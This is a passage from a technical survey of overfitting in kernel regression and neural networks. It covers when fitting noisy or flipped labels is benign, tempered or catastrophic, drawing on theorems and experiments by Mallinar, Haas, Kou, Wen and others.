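In practice, engineers collect more examples of the same kind, so n grows and d does not. Mallinar and colleagues applied the formula above to kernel regression without a ridge penalty, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel. As n grows the noise dominates, and the risk approaches σ²n/(n − sum of Lᵢ²). The recovered shares Lᵢ always add up to n, so what matters is how they are spread:

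- If the eigenvalues fall very fast, the predictor recovers about n directions almost completely and ignores the rest. The sum of Lᵢ² is then close to n and the risk explodes. The Gaussian kernel behaves this way, so its overfitting is catastrophic.
- If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−α) with α > 1, the risk approaches ασ², which is tempered.
- If they fall only just fast enough to have a finite sum, the predictor recovers a little of very many directions, and the overfitting is benign.

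Infinitely wide ReLU networks in the linear approximation have α = 1 + 1/d, so their excess risk approaches σ²/d. The Laplace kernel, a sharply peaked measure of similarity, has the same α.

In one dimension, the formula predicts an excess risk of σ² for the Laplace kernel. As the data grow, the kernel's interpolating predictor approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. A new input lies a random fraction u of the way between two neighbours, so label noise contributes σ²((1 − u)² + u²) to the excess risk. Averaging over u gives the true value, 2σ²/3. The formula gets the regime right but overstates the excess risk by half, because it treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as if they were random Gaussian variables.

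Haas and colleagues proved without that approximation that such predictors are not benign. Their theorem covers kernels whose functions have limited smoothness, and it does not require an exact fit. If a predictor's training error is below σ² by a constant fraction, and the predictor is not much rougher than the smoothest function that fits every label, then its excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ², however large n is. A second theorem extends this to the kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided the inputs lie on part of a sphere.

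For its training error to fall below σ², a predictor must differ substantially from f⋆ at a constant fraction of the n training points. If the predictor is smooth, each of these errors spreads over a region about as wide as the gap between neighbouring points, which is about 1/n of the input space by volume. The number of these regions is proportional to n, so together they cover a constant fraction of the space.

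The way out is to let the predictor have spikes. Haas and colleagues add a second, very narrow kernel to an ordinary one:

k(x, x′) = k₀(x, x′) + λs(x, x′),

where s is 1 when x = x′ and drops to almost zero a tiny distance away. The matrix of s over the training inputs is nearly the identity, so the predictor that fits every label is

f(x) = [k₀(x) + λs(x)]·(K₀ + λI)⁻¹y.

At a new input, s(x) is almost zero, so the prediction is nearly that of ordinary ridge regression with penalty λ. At a training input, the extra term moves the prediction to the noisy label. The memorising part of the kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed works the same way. If λ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow fast enough as n grows, the excess risk goes to zero in any fixed dimension. With a well-chosen λ, it does so at nearly the best possible rate.

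In a wide network, a small change to the activation function produces the same spikes. Haas and colleagues modified the ReLU by adding a sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100. They trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully, while the modified one fitted every point and came close to the optimal test error. When they removed the sine waves from the trained network, the smooth signal remained. The experiment is tiny, and Haas and colleagues do not know how to design such activation functions for more complex architectures and datasets.

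### Classification with flipped labels

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved conditions under which a network that learns its own features can fit flipped labels without harm. As in Han and colleagues' data, one patch of each input holds the pattern, μ or −μ, and the other holds d-dimensional Gaussian noise with variance τ² per coordinate. The flip rate is ρ. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the first-layer filters, while the output weights stay fixed.

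During training, each filter equals its starting value plus a multiple of the signal μ and a multiple of each training example's noise patch. The coefficient of μ measures how well the filter has learned the signal, and the other coefficients measure how far it has memorised individual examples. Correctly labelled examples increase the coefficient of μ, and flipped ones decrease it. Kou and colleagues showed that the network fits all the examples at nearly the same pace, so a flipped example does not have a much larger effect than a correct one, even though it is harder to fit. The correct examples therefore have the larger combined effect if flips are rare enough, although the theorem does not specify how rare.

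Throughout training, the signal part stays at about ‖μ‖²/(τ²d) times the sum of the memorised parts. By the time the network has fitted the data, the memorised part for each example is of order 1, ignoring logarithms, so the signal part is of order n‖μ‖²/(τ²d). At a new input, each memorised patch overlaps slightly with the fresh noise, by about 1/√d, and the n overlaps have random signs. Together they add a random number of order √(n/d) to the output. Dividing the signal by this random number and squaring gives

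S = n‖μ‖⁴/(τ⁴d).

The theorem shows that if S is above a constant C₁, the error on observed labels is at most ρ + exp(−S/C₂), close to the Bayes error ρ. If S is below a smaller constant C₃, the error on observed labels is at least ρ + 0.1, so the error on true labels is at least 0.1/(1 − 2ρ). The two conditions match only up to constant factors, and the theorem does not cover values of S between C₃ and C₁.

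Suppose there are 1,000 examples, patches of 10 million numbers and τ = 1. S reaches 1 when the signal has length 10, while the noise patch has length about 3,162. Ignoring constants, a signal about 300 times shorter than the noise can therefore be enough. In Kou and colleagues' simulation with 20 examples, a flip rate of 0.1, patches of 100 numbers and a signal of length 5, S was 125. The training loss went to zero and the test error reached the Bayes error of 0.1.

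The error depends on the ratio of the two parts of the weights, as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, so it is not a sum of two terms. The split resembles one into bias and variance because one part carries the pattern and the other depends on the particular sample. However, the signal part does not correspond to low bias in the earlier sense, which requires averaging over retrainings. The network also memorises the noise patches of correctly labelled examples, so the memorised part is not just the effect of wrong labels, and the condition on S does not contain ρ.

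The theorem requires d to be larger than about n², so it does not apply when the data grow and the inputs stay the same size. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) studied a similar model with a weak signal. Ordinary gradient descent again left an error that did not vanish, while adding random label noise to the updates kept the network from memorising the noise patches, so it learned the signal.

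Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied the case where the number of weights is only a constant multiple r of the number of examples. For a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes, they proved that fitting flipped labels exactly leaves an error on true labels that does not shrink with more data, whereas with clean labels the error does shrink. Their lower bound is proportional to (ρ/r)exp(−cr/ρ), where c is an unknown constant. If c were 1, with r = 2 and ρ = 0.2, this expression would be about 0.000005. The theorem therefore rules out benign overfitting in the strict sense, but permits an excess error too small to measure.

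### A random network that fits corrupted labels

These results depend on how training selects a network from those that fit the data. In Madhow and Wang's October 2026 analysis, the selection is purely random. Their error bound levels off at order Wε, where W is the network's width and ε is the share of corrupted labels.

The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. A small network that computes the true function can be extended to fit the corrupted labels by adding a narrow bump at each of them. The large architecture contains a huge number of copies of this extended network, because the spare units can stay switched off while most of their weights take any value. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs can match the clean labels only by chance, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with t and the number of clean labels. So most of the networks that fit the data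 are wrong on only a small share of inputs. The argument works even if an adversary picks which labels to corrupt after seeing the inputs. The randomly chosen network need not contain any bumps.

The guaranteed error does not fall below Wε, but the true error may be lower. With plenty of data and a continuous true function, one nearest neighbour misses the true value with probability about ε, so the guarantee is weaker than this by a factor of W. The result also holds only over a range of training-set sizes, because the logarithms in the bound eventually make it grow with n. It therefore doesn't establish whether random interpolating networks are tempered or benign.

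### Which kind real networks show

Mallinar and colleagues trained networks until they fitted every label, at several flip rates and on increasingly large training sets, and measured the error on true labels. On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, the error of a wide residual network rose with the flip rate and settled above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, the limiting error rose by about as much as the flip rate, as it does for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. At a flip rate of 0.2, the error is therefore about 0.2 on true labels and 0.32 on observed labels.

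The same happened when a three-layer network was trained on points from a sphere that all had the same true class, with a few labels flipped. Even with many examples, it did not learn the constant answer. The Bayes predictor is a constant, which any network can represent, so the error comes from the flips alone.

Wen and colleagues used a looser definition, under which overfitting is benign if validation performance does not drop as the network fits more of the training data. By that standard, an 18-layer residual network overfitted benignly on ordinary CIFAR-10. When they flipped 10 to 60 per cent of the labels, its validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply. On ImageNet, which is known to contain mislabelled images, a 50-layer network trained for 500 epochs also got worse as it fitted more labels.

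With 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, widening a 16-layer network fourfold reduced the harm from fitting the noisy labels. Its final accuracy rose, while its best accuracy during training hardly changed. This agrees with the theory for linear classifiers, where having more weights per example lets a model fit the noise with less effect on its predictions. The effect of scaling therefore depends on whether the network or the dataset grows. If engineers add only data, the number of weights per example falls, and the benign results for growing dimensions no longer apply.

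Tempered overfitting does not imply that stopping earlier would be better. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that the final error can be above the Bayes error and still be the lowest of the whole run. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most and left tests on much larger datasets and models to later work. Even on ImageNet, Wen and colleagues had only about ten weights per training image, and the limiting error as the training set grows cannot be determined from a single training-set size.
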